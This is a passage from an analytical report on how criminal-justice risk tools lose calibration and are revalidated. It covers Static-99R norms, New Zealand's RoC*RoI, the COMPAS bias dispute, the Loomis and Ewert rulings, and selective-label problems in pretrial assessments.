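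The relative risk is less steady in the high-risk samples, where each point multiplies the odds by only about 1.28. Selection would produce this, because a man with a low score gets into such a sample only if something else about him worries staff. Reoffending rates at low scores are therefore higher than the scores alone would suggest.

Sexual recidivism rates have also fallen. Lussier and McCuish (2024), in *Revisiting the sexual recidivism drop in Canada and the United States*, pooled 468 studies and found a drop of 45% to 60% since the 1970s, after allowing for changes in research methods. Norms always lag behind such a fall. Helmus points out that a ten-year rate generally comes from men released at least fifteen years before publication, and the 2021 routine table still includes a Canadian sample with releases going back to 1976.

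The 2021 update was probably too small, at least for the United States. Helmus describes studies of 1,626 men in California and 17,455 in Texas in which about half as many reoffended as the routine norms predicted. Some of that gap may come from records that list a sexual offence as a violent one or as a parole violation. Across five field studies the average E/O index was 1.88, and cutting the predictions as much as the 2021 norms did would still leave them more than 50% above the observed rates. The routine table does not include the Texas sample, which is more than twice the size of the table's entire sample.

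### A legal threshold and two tables

About 20 US states allow civil commitment, in which a court can detain a man indefinitely after his prison sentence ends if it finds him likely to commit another sexual offence. In some of these states, "likely" means a risk above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the most severe restrictions of liberty depends on the least reliable number that risk tools produce.

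The relevant period is usually the rest of the man's life. Nobody has followed enough men for that long, so the developers project 20-year rates from shorter ones. They found that a man's yearly risk falls by a constant amount in log-odds for each year he stays free of sexual offences. From the five-year rate they can therefore work out the risk in the first year, then add up the declining risks over twenty. These are the figures in Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook*:

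| Score | Men with this score or higher | Five years, routine | Five years, high-risk | Twenty years, routine | Twenty years, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 7.6% | 17.6% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 4.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |

No score reaches a 50% reoffending rate within five years on either table. Over twenty years, a man needs an 8 to reach it on the routine table and a 7 on the high-risk one. Choosing the high-risk table therefore raises the share of men whose score alone passes the legal test from 1.5% to 4%. The choice can also matter at lower scores. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* (Hanson, Lee and Thornton, 2022) reports that decision-makers routinely treat rates somewhat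 below 50% as "more likely than not", so a man with a 6 might qualify at the high-risk table's 44.5% but not at the routine table's 31.2%.

The developers advise evaluators to use the routine table unless there is a strong reason not to, such as a high score on a separate measure of the man's current problems. They also say the choice of table makes little difference at scores of 6 or more. That was fair for the 2016 tables, where the five-year rates for a score of 6 were about 5 percentage points apart. In 2021 the developers lowered the rates in the routine table and left the high-risk table unchanged, so the gap at a score of 6 is now 8 percentage points and the margins of error no longer overlap.

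The 2022 study is the best test of the high-risk table. The researchers selected 190 Canadian men with many known problems and followed most of them for more than 20 years. The table predicted 44% too many reoffenders at five years and 13% too many at ten, but was exactly right at twenty. The routine norms fitted these men about as well, which suggests that evaluators who insist on the high-risk table gain little. In a subgroup of 99 men with both very high scores and many problems, 52% reoffended sexually within 20 years. Evaluators can therefore identify a group near the legal threshold, but with only 99 men, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. The rate may also be lower for similar men today, because half of these men had left custody or entered the study by the mid-1990s and reoffending has fallen since then.

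The norms also count offences such as exhibitionism, which many commitment laws do not, so they can overstate the risk those laws address. In an Austrian sample, leaving such offences out cut the five-year rate from 6% to 4%. But the norms exclude offences that never come to light, and Helmus thinks the true rate is higher than the recorded one by an amount nobody can yet estimate well.

Evaluators have a lot of discretion, and which side employs them seems to affect their choices. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, a survey of 109 evaluators, found that those who usually worked for the defence favoured the routine table and five-year rates, while those who usually worked for the prosecution favoured the high-risk table and ten-year rates.

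A local rate would settle some of this, but a Wisconsin case shows how hard it can be for a defendant to get one. The state's expert had concluded that the defendant, Jendusa, was more likely than not to reoffend. During cross-examination, the expert disclosed that the corrections department had its own database of men it had assessed for commitment. Criminal Legal News reports that a colleague had emailed him a preliminary analysis two years earlier, which he had not read. The analysis put the reoffending rate at about 7%, a third of the rate he had relied on, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Important 980 defense win* (2021). The state supreme court upheld the order to give the defence the data. The 7% is not a fair replacement for the norms, because the state presumably released the men it considered lowest risk. A fair comparison would have to compare reoffending rates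 at each score.

Sreenivasan and colleagues concluded instead from the shifting norms that evaluators should give more weight to clinical judgement. The evidence on accuracy is against them. Helmus reviews several studies in which letting staff override a tool's result made predictions less accurate. In Minnesota, a committee including a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist assigned risk levels to 441 men after seeing their scores. The committee's levels had little or no relation to later arrests, while levels based on the tool alone were strongly related to them.

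### Ranks instead of percentages

If the ranking is stable but the rates are not, evaluators could report only the ranking. Helmus argues that this is enough for almost all decisions. A prison with 50 places on a treatment programme needs to identify the 50 riskiest men, and they are the same men whether they reoffend at 20% or 10%. The workbook gives a percentile for each score, so an evaluator can write that a man with a 6 scores higher than 92% of convicted men.

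A Swedish study shows what the percentile leaves out. Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, followed 100 men for five years after release. Eleven reoffended sexually. Of the 31 men who scored 6 or more, eight reoffended, so only 26% of the high-risk labels proved right. The label caught 73% of the men who reoffended and also fell on 26% of those who did not. Suppose that these two percentages stay the same while the base rate changes:

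| Reoffenders per 1,000 men | Labelled high risk | Of whom reoffend | Labels that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 352 | 145 | 41% |
| 110 | 310 | 80 | 26% |
| 70 | 291 | 51 | 17% |
| 40 | 277 | 29 | 10% |

The bottom row is close to current conditions, since Hanson, Lee and Thornton cite an average rate of 4.2% across 13 recent studies. A man who scores 6 ranks about the same in every row, but his label is four times as likely to be right in the first row as in the last. A court cannot tell from a percentile which row applies, and the workbook warns that nobody can infer a rate from a percentile. A judge who has to decide whether a man is more likely than not to reoffend needs to know his absolute risk. If she is told that he is riskier than 92% of other men, she may well take that as an answer, although it describes only his relative risk.

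Leaving out the percentages may also make men look more dangerous. The same score can be described as "nearly four times the rate of the typical man" or as "17.6% within five years". The workbook reports that people tend to judge risk as highest when they see risk ratios or named levels, and as lowest when they see recidivism rates.

Percentiles also go out of date. The current ones come from 2,011 Canadians released between 1990 and 2005. If today's prisoners are older, more of them lose points for age, and a score of 2 now outranks more men than the table shows. Percentiles are much easier to update than the rates, because updating them takes only the scores of people now in the system, with no wait to see who reoffends.

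Ranks are the better basis for allocating treatment and supervision, but courts that must apply a threshold still need a probability, preferably estimated from local data and reported with its margin of error.

### New Zealand's RoC*RoI

The errors of New Zealand's main risk tool, RoC*RoI, were concentrated in one group, so a new table would not have been enough to correct them. RoC*RoI (risk of reconviction times risk of imprisonment) estimates the chance that someone will be both reconvicted and imprisoned within five years. A computer calculates the estimate from about 35 facts, mostly about the person's criminal record. The Department of Corrections brought the tool into general use in 2001 and relies on it for parole reports and for deciding who gets a place on a rehabilitation programme.

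The developers had fitted the weights to people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Johnston, the department's head of research, reports in *Assessing risk of re-offending* that the scores stayed remarkably accurate for released prisoners into the late 2010s but not for people on community sentences. Of every 100 people on community sentences with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the tool predicted that 45 would go to prison within five years, but only about half that many did.

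Changes in law and policing had altered what a criminal record meant. In October 2007 New Zealand introduced new community sentences, so people convicted of moderately serious offences became less likely to go to prison. Police pursued drink-driving harder, however, and a change in the law made prison more likely for that offence. The errors were largest for offences such as burglary and driving.

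If the department had lowered everyone's odds enough to bring 45% down to 22.5%, a prisoner whose 45% was correct would have been wrongly moved from the medium band (30% to 70%) to the low one. Separate corrections for prisoners and people on community sentences would have fixed each group's average, but not the errors for particular offences.

The department's statisticians therefore kept the same variables but re-estimated all the weights, using data on about 40,000 people who left prison or started a community sentence in 2011. Johnston calls this recalibration, but in this report's terms it is retraining. The retrained model gives more weight to earlier convictions, their seriousness and the pace of offending, and less to driving and drug offences.

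Outside reviewers then checked the work, including Randolph Grace of the University of Canterbury, whose statisticians had helped build the original tool. Grace reported in 2018 that he could replicate the results and that the predictions were accurate. The department recalculated the score of everyone it was managing, and staff individually assessed the people whose risk band might change. By February 2021 the change was going smoothly, according to Johnston.

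How much the accuracy improved is unclear. Johnston's article gives no AUC for the new version, no comparison of predicted and observed rates, and no test on people sentenced after 2011. Johnston writes that the tool predicts very well for Māori but gives no figures. The new weights are probably more accurate than the old ones, but by 2021, ten years had passed since the people they were based on entered the data.

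Johnston argues that the old errors probably did no one an injustice, because sentencing judges do not see the scores and people on community sentences do not have parole hearings. At worst, someone had to attend a programme they did not need, which is a much smaller harm than indefinite detention. But staff treated people in the 0.4 to 0.5 range as medium risk when their true risk was low, and some of those people may have taken programme places from others who needed them more.

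## Error rates in different groups, from COMPAS to the Ewert ruling

New Zealand's corrections department identified the problem with RoC*RoI by comparing predicted and observed rates. Analysts who studied COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that many US courts and prisons use, examined the same defendants but disagreed about whether anything was wrong with it.

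COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant), rates people from 1 to 10 for general recidivism and separately for violence. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, the scores mainly informed decisions about whom to release before trial. Researchers at Florida State University tested the tool there in 2010, in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. The dispute began in 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in the ProPublica story *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants.

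ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records and looked for new offences within two years, leaving out traffic tickets. Their error rates cover 7,214 people and count both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

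| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

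ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of bias and relied on two other measures. These were "accuracy equity", meaning that the scores rank black and white defendants equally well, and "predictive parity", meaning that a higher-risk label is right about equally often for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, similarly argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in Federal Probation, that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and that the scores meant about the same thing for both races.

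ProPublica's own figures largely support these replies. The chance of ranking a pair of people correctly was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants, and the rates in the last row of the table differ by only four points. Where the rates differed, black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. In the low band, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. The federal reviewers found the opposite pattern in PATTERN's general tables, although the COMPAS bands are wide and black defendants may simply have had higher scores within them.

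### Why the error rates could not match

The disagreement comes from arithmetic. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. If the tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, it correctly labels (1 − FNR) × p × N people. If a share PPV of its higher-risk labels prove right, each correct label comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

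FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula contains no assumption about how the tool works, so it holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people 60% of the labels prove right and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders, but the groups reoffend at different rates:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
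| Reoffenders labelled higher risk | 325 | 260 |
| Others labelled higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool treats the groups identically by two measures, yet their false positive rates are 14 points apart. To lower the first group's rate to 29% while keeping its labels 60% accurate, the tool would have to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. All three measures can match only if the groups have equal base rates or the labels are never wrong. *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test* (Murphy, 2017) reports that four groups of scholars prompted by the ProPublica story had separately reached this conclusion by the end of 2016.

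The identity also splits the gap in Broward into three factors. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from black defendants' lower miss rate, and 0.85 from their slightly more accurate labels. But the miss rates differ partly because the base rates do, since a group with more high scores has fewer of its reoffenders below the cut-point.

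*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the base rates were too high because of a data-processing mistake. The reporters dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. If those two rates do not change at all, the identity implies that only about 52% of higher-risk labels were correct, compared with the 61% that ProPublica reported. The correction therefore does not change ProPublica's main finding, but it makes the tool look less useful than either side had thought.

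### What a monitor should watch

The same arithmetic causes trouble for yearly checks of a tool. Suppose an agency uses the tool from the start of this report, which puts 600 people at a 20% risk and 400 at 50%, and labels everyone at 45% or above. Two groups start with this mix, and then one changes in one of the two ways described earlier. Either a new law diverts minor cases, leaving 300 people at 20% and 700 at 50%, or everyone's odds of reoffending fall by a third.

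| | Base rate | Calibration | False positive rate | False negative rate | Labels that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 32% | Exact | 29% | 38% | 50% |
| Minor cases diverted | 41% | Exact | 59% | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's odds fall by a third | 25% | Predicts 30% too many | 32% | 35% | 40% |

After the diversion, the two groups' false positive rates are 30 points apart, though the tool is still calibrated for both and nobody's score has changed. One group's rate doubled because most of the people who were easy to classify as low risk are no longer in the sample. After the fall in crime, the gap is only 2 points, though the tool now overestimates one group's risk. A reviewer who monitored only false positive rates would flag the tool after the diversion, when it is still calibrated, and miss the need to recalibrate it after the fall in crime.

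Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. The table supports that view when the aim is to diagnose the model. But the rates still measure how many of the people who would not have reoffended bear the consequences of a label. If 45% of such people in one group are labelled high risk, that is a reason to ask whether the cut-point is too low or whether the label should lead to detention, even if every probability is right.

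A reviewer should decide before seeing the results to test the model by its calibration within each group and the policy built on it by its error rates. Otherwise anyone can pick the measure that supports the conclusion they want, as both sides did in Broward without inventing any figures. The reviewer also has to fix the cut-point in advance. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk, instead of about twice as likely.

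A calibration check by group would have shown a different problem in Broward County. Of the people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. The same label therefore indicated a different risk for men and women, and the county could have acted on this without settling any argument about fairness. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

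### Loomis and the duty to warn

Two months after the ProPublica story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the vendor's secrecy kept him from challenging the tool's accuracy.

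In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant. The judges held that a court may consider COMPAS, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have independent reasons for the sentence. They also required every report containing a score to warn the judge, among other things, that the vendor keeps its method secret, that studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it had not been validated in Wisconsin. The report must also warn that risk tools "must be constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy" as populations change.

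The court required that judges be told monitoring is necessary, but it did not require anyone to do the monitoring. It said the warnings should be updated as new data arrive, without saying who should collect the data or by when. An agency could therefore comply indefinitely by printing the same warning, even if it never checked its tool.

Re-norming is also much weaker than it sounds, because it can be done without knowing who reoffended, as with the percentiles for Static-99R. A COMPAS score is a person's rank in a comparison population, called the norm group, so a 7 means that the person's raw total falls in the seventh tenth from the bottom. A man whose total is higher than those of 65% of a national norm group gets a 7. If people in Wisconsin tend to have higher totals, he may outrank only 55% of them and get a 6, with no change in his risk. If everyone's odds of reoffending halved,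 re-norming would not change any scores.

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections had already re-normed COMPAS. Its notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), replaced the vendor's national norm groups, drawn from six other states, with one based on 76,776 Wisconsin assessments. The change took effect on 25 January 2016 and did not apply to people already scored. The warning that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample was therefore out of date for new assessments when the court ordered it.

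The department had used COMPAS statewide since 2012, and it and the counties had completed more than 250,000 assessments before the switch. In March 2017, eight months after the ruling, a department official, Jared Hoy, briefed the state's Council on Offender Reentry (2017). According to the minutes, the department had added information for judges to its reports and was working on a validation study to test accuracy across the whole population. Its researchers were still trying to get arrest data. Hoy also told the council that later articles had "largely debunked" ProPublica's analysis, citing Lowenkamp. The validation study was meant to answer the same question for Wisconsin, so it was early to be confident.

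Hoy describes the tool as correct about 70% to 73% of the time, but these numbers look like AUCs, not the share of people the tool classified correctly at its cut-point. In Broward, that share was 65% before the correction to the data.

As far as the public record shows, the department has not announced the study's result. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) used the department's data in an undergraduate thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, and found that people with higher COMPAS levels were reincarcerated more often, but still called for rigorous external validation. Reincarceration is a weak substitute for arrest data because officials who know the score may help decide who goes back to prison.

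The scores do affect sentences. Murphy describes Paul Zilly, a white man who stole a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw a high score for violence and gave him two years in prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said that he would probably have given this sentence without the score. His account was enough to establish the score's effect in this case, although the Dutch government argued that nobody could establish afterwards what OxRec had changed.

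### What secrecy prevented

Northpointe treats its score calculations as a trade secret. The day before ProPublica published its story, Northpointe gave the news organization the basics of its formula, which takes account of education and employment, but did not share the calculations themselves. In *Loomis*, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS uses sex. Loomis believed that sex counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the department only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court upheld the use of sex without knowing which was true, reasoning that it made the tool more accurate.

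The judges held that Loomis could still check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that his scores were wrong. Checking the answers could reveal that a clerk had miscounted his arrests, but not that the tool had a wrong weight or a programming error. One concurring justice wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and that neither side's lawyers could answer most questions about how it worked. Northpointe had asked to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court had refused without giving a reason.

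Researchers have also had to guess which inputs COMPAS uses. A 2018 paper in Science Advances treated it as a model with 137 inputs, the number of items in its questionnaire. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of those items measure people's needs and play no part in the risk score. Yet *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a university study of a New Mexico jail published in 2026, still describes COMPAS as combining 137 questions to classify risk.

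Outsiders could still test the predictions of COMPAS despite its secrecy. ProPublica calculated every error rate above from scores and court records alone. Because it published its data, Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and others could rerun the analysis, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to test the tool on Hispanic defendants, a group the original story had not examined closely. But outsiders could not compare the code with a published formula, as inspectors did in the check that exposed OxRec. Nor could they work out which items caused a gap between groups or re-estimate the weights. An agency that buys a secret tool can find out that it has stopped working, but has to rely on the vendor to learn why.

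In Wisconsin, missing outcome data delayed revalidation more than the trade secret did. The department already had the scores and needed arrest records, not the formula, to test them.

### Ewert and the duty to find out

In April 2000, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, complained that the prison service was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. He eventually challenged the use of a psychopathy checklist, Static-99 and three other scales for violent or sexual reoffending in court. Their scores influenced his security classification, decisions on his requests for escorted absences and the service's recommendations on parole.

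The Correctional Service of Canada conceded there were open questions and said it would get an opinion from an independent body, but never did. In June 2005 it closed Ewert's grievance, saying it was reviewing its assessment tools. Two courts then dismissed his challenge as premature because of that review. When the case came to trial years later, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

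In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted a law requiring the Correctional Service of Canada to take all reasonable steps to keep information about offenders "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that the law concerned record-keeping and that an actuarial score could not be accurate or inaccurate. Seven of the nine judges disagreed. They thought that because the government defended actuarial tools by saying that science could validate them, it was all the more reasonable to expect the service to check whether they were valid.

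The central question was who should lose when there is no evidence. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools produced, or were likely to produce, false results for Indigenous people. That standard rewards an agency for not studying its tools, since only the service had the records needed for a proper study. The Supreme Court held that Ewert did not have to prove the tools wrong, because it was enough that the service had known of credible doubts since 2000, could feasibly have done the research, and had done none. The service had already shown it could do such research when it studied other tools over similar doubts and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

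The missing evidence weakened Ewert's constitutional claims. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought cultural bias was likely but could not say whether it was slight or severe. He discounted a 2013 study in which the psychopathy checklist did predict reoffending by Indigenous people, partly because its sample was small. Without proof that the tools overestimated risk, the court found no violation of Ewert's rights to liberty or equality. It noted that a tool could also underestimate risk.

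Two judges dissented on the main point. They read the law as covering facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, and thought Ewert should have challenged individual decisions instead. Under their reading, prisoners would have to dispute scores one at a time, and no prisoner can show from his own case that a tool is badly calibrated for a whole population.

*Ewert* goes further than *Loomis* because it requires research. To keep using the five tools for Indigenous prisoners, the service had to study whether and how far the tools worked differently for them, and then stop, limit or modify their use if the results called for it. But the court set no deadline, did not specify how large a difference would be too large, and did not order the service to report back. The ruling covered only those five tools. Leitch argues in *The Constitutionality of Classification* that the service's Custody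 Rating Scale, a 12-item tool for recommending security levels, includes items that do not predict what they should, particularly for Indigenous prisoners.

Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law. The trial judge's order against using the scores in his case was not reinstated, and every decision that had relied on them remained valid. To overturn one, he would have to bring a new case.

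## Pretrial tools, where decisions change the outcomes used to check them

Tools for prisons and probation predict what people will do in the community, and nearly everyone they score ends up there. A pretrial tool predicts what an arrested person will do before the case ends. If a judge keeps that person in jail until then, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. If the judge releases the person and the court sends reminders or assigns a supervisor, the outcome depends partly on those measures.

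### What the Public Safety Assessment scores

At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person and on what conditions. Judges usually weigh the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new offence, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), though some states' laws mention only the first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in several US states use, predicts both and adds a warning about violence, as APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) explains. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built the tool from about 750,000 cases. Court staff fill it in from the person's age, current charges and record:

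| Output | Facts that raise it |
|---|---|
| Failure to appear, 1 to 6 | A pending charge; any prior conviction; a missed court date in the past two years; an older missed court date |
| New criminal activity, 1 to 6 | Being 22 or younger; a pending charge; a prior misdemeanour, felony or violent conviction; a missed court date in the past two years; a prior sentence to incarceration |
| New violent criminal activity, flag or no flag | A violent current charge, especially at 20 or younger; a pending charge; any prior conviction; a prior violent conviction |

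The judge sees a score, such as 4, rather than a percentage. Each jurisdiction creates its own grid that turns the two scores into recommended conditions, from release without supervision to close monitoring. To learn what a 4 means locally, a court has to look at what earlier people who scored 4 did, and it can do this only for those whom judges released.

### Two validations in New Mexico

The newest revalidation, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), covers felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. It follows *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024), which covers Albuquerque's county from July 2017 to June 2023.

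| | Bernalillo County (2024) | Two other districts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 22,387 | 10,872 |
| Missed a court date | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| … at score 1 and at score 6 | 11% and 45% | 10% and 51.5% |
| New offence | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| … at score 1 and at score 6 | 8% and 30% | 8% and 40% |
| New violent offence, without and with the flag | 4.0% and 8.7% | 4.7% and 12.7% |
| AUC for missed dates, new offences, violence flag | 0.66, 0.64, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.58 |

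The two scores rank people moderately well, but the violence flag ranks them poorly. For Black defendants in Bernalillo County, the flag's AUC was 0.53, and the margin of error included 0.5. Severson and colleagues could not repeat that test in the other districts because the records lacked race or ethnicity for 65% of people.

The researchers started with 53,268 cases from six districts and kept a fifth of them. The main obstacle was the jails' release logs, which were missing for at least 40% of cases and sometimes handwritten. Without a release date, a researcher can't tell whether someone with a clean record behaved well after release or was still in jail.

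The final sample may still include both released and detained people. The researchers write that they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout, but their table lists only 9,067 of 10,871 people as released before trial. If the other 1,804 stayed in jail and the study counted them as successes, about 29% of released people missed a court date, not 24%.

### People who stay in jail

In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson kept 22,387 closed cases and excluded 9,901 in which the person had spent no time in the community. About three in ten cases therefore had no outcome to check. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, discussed below, calls this problem "selective labels."

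Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 people with the same score a 50% chance of a new offence. The judge has information that the tool doesn't use, such as a threat made to a witness. She detains the 50 people whose risk is 65% and releases the 50 whose risk is 35%. A reviewer who later checks the released group expects 25 new offences and finds about 18. He concludes that the tool overpredicts by about 40%.

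He then recalibrates it by subtracting 0.62 from everyone's log-odds, so the model gives the next 100 people with that score a 35% risk. Their actual average risk is still 50%. If judges believe the new figure and release all of them, 50 will reoffend, not the predicted 35.

The tool's measured ranking accuracy falls too. If the example also includes 100 people whom the tool correctly puts at 20%, and the judge releases them all, the AUC among the 150 people released is 0.59. It would have been 0.66 if everyone had been released, but the judge detained the riskiest half of the high scorers.

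The size and direction of the error depend on whom the judge detains. If she had chosen the 50 detainees at random, the reoffending rate among the released half would have been 50%, and the check would have been right. If she had mistakenly held the safer half, the tool would have seemed to underpredict reoffending. An evaluator who sees only the outcomes of released people cannot tell which of these happened.

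Some evidence suggests that judges notice things the score leaves out. In Bernalillo County, they followed the recommended conditions in 79% of cases. When they chose lighter conditions, the odds of a new offence were about 15% lower than when they followed the recommendation, after adjustment for the score and other recorded facts. Judges may have recognised people who were safer than their scores suggested, but fewer offences may also be detected under lighter supervision.

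### When the warning works

Text-message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth in New York City, according to research by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020). A court that sends them to people with high scores makes the tool's warnings look wrong. Suppose a tool correctly puts 100 people at a 20% risk of missing court and another 100 at 40%, and the court acts only on the second group:

| What the court does for the 40% group | Lower group misses | Higher group misses | Predicted, then observed | AUC |
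|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 60, 60 | 0.62 |
| Sends reminders that cut missed dates by a fifth | 20 | 32 | 60, 52 | 0.58 |
| Gives intensive help that halves missed dates | 20 | 20 | 60, 40 | 0.50 |
| Sets conditions that make people fail more often | 20 | 50 | 60, 70 | 0.66 |

In the court that halved the problem, the tool now ranks people no better than guessing. The AUC is highest of the four in the court that did harm, perhaps by ordering daytime check-ins that caused people to lose their jobs.

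*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens in medicine, where a hospital might deny radiotherapy to the patients with the worst outlook even though they would gain most from it. If an institution used to treat nobody and now treats people at high risk of a bad outcome, a rise in the AUC indicates harm and a fall indicates benefit. If it used to treat everybody and now treats only the high-risk group, a rise indicates benefit and a fall indicates harm. A reviewer therefore has to know what the institution did before it adopted the tool.

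They also proved that if a model is calibrated, meaning its predictions match the observed rates, both before and after people start acting on it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the people affected. Before adoption, the prediction for a group equals its rate under the old treatment. Afterwards, the same prediction equals its rate under the new treatment. The two rates must therefore be equal, so changing the treatment had no effect on the group's rate.

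The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each person and an old policy that treated everyone or no one. It also judges usefulness only by the predicted outcome, so it misses other benefits. For example, a court might learn from the PSA that it can stop supervising low scorers without a rise in missed dates. The tool would stay perfectly calibrated, and many people would be spared pointless appointments. Even so, the result undermines the usual reading of a revalidation, which takes good calibration after adoption as a sign that nothing is wrong and overprediction as a sign that the tool has drifted.

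The two explanations are hard to separate in real data. In Bernalillo County, 28.6% of people for whom the grid recommended the second level of monitoring missed a court date, compared with 29.2% at the third level and 29.3% at the fourth. Stricter monitoring may have lowered the riskier groups' rates to about the same as the others', or the grid may not have separated people by their risk of missing court.

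### When the rules change

The chance that someone misses at least one court date also depends on how many they have. Someone with an independent 5% chance of missing each hearing has a 14% chance of missing at least one of three and a 26% chance of missing at least one of six.

In March 2022 the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. Bernalillo County's data contain 21 such hearings for 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 for 2022 and 2023. Severson and Ferguson report that 19.7% of people missed a court date in cases opened before the pandemic, 29.7% in cases opened during it and 33.5% in cases opened afterwards. New offences did not change significantly. Severson and Ferguson think the extra hearings are probably the main reason more people missed court dates, and slower cases also gave people more time to miss one.

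The dates fit that explanation only loosely. The pandemic period in the data starts two years before the court's order, and the last group contains only cases that opened and closed within about two months in 2023. Still, the rise is large. As with Static-99R, the rate at a given score changed, but the ranking did not get worse. The AUC for missed dates was 0.64 in the county's first validation, which ended in March 2020, and 0.66 in this one.

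A new bail law can have a similar effect by changing who goes free. In the example of 100 people at 50%, a law that led the judge to release everyone would raise the observed rate from 35% to 50% even if nobody behaved differently. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose slightly, as did missed court dates and pretrial crime, and that judges then gradually returned to their old habits. A reviewer comparing the years before and after the law would have been comparing different groups of released people.

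### Ways to recover the missing evidence

Some judges release more people than others, and courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose two judges each get 200 people like those in the earlier example, half with a 65% chance of reoffending and half with a 35% chance. The strict judge releases 100 people, and 35 reoffend. The lenient judge releases the same kinds of people plus 60 more, and 74 of the 160 reoffend. The difference implies that 39 of the extra 60 people reoffended, which gives the reviewer an estimated rate of 65% for people the strict judge would have detained.

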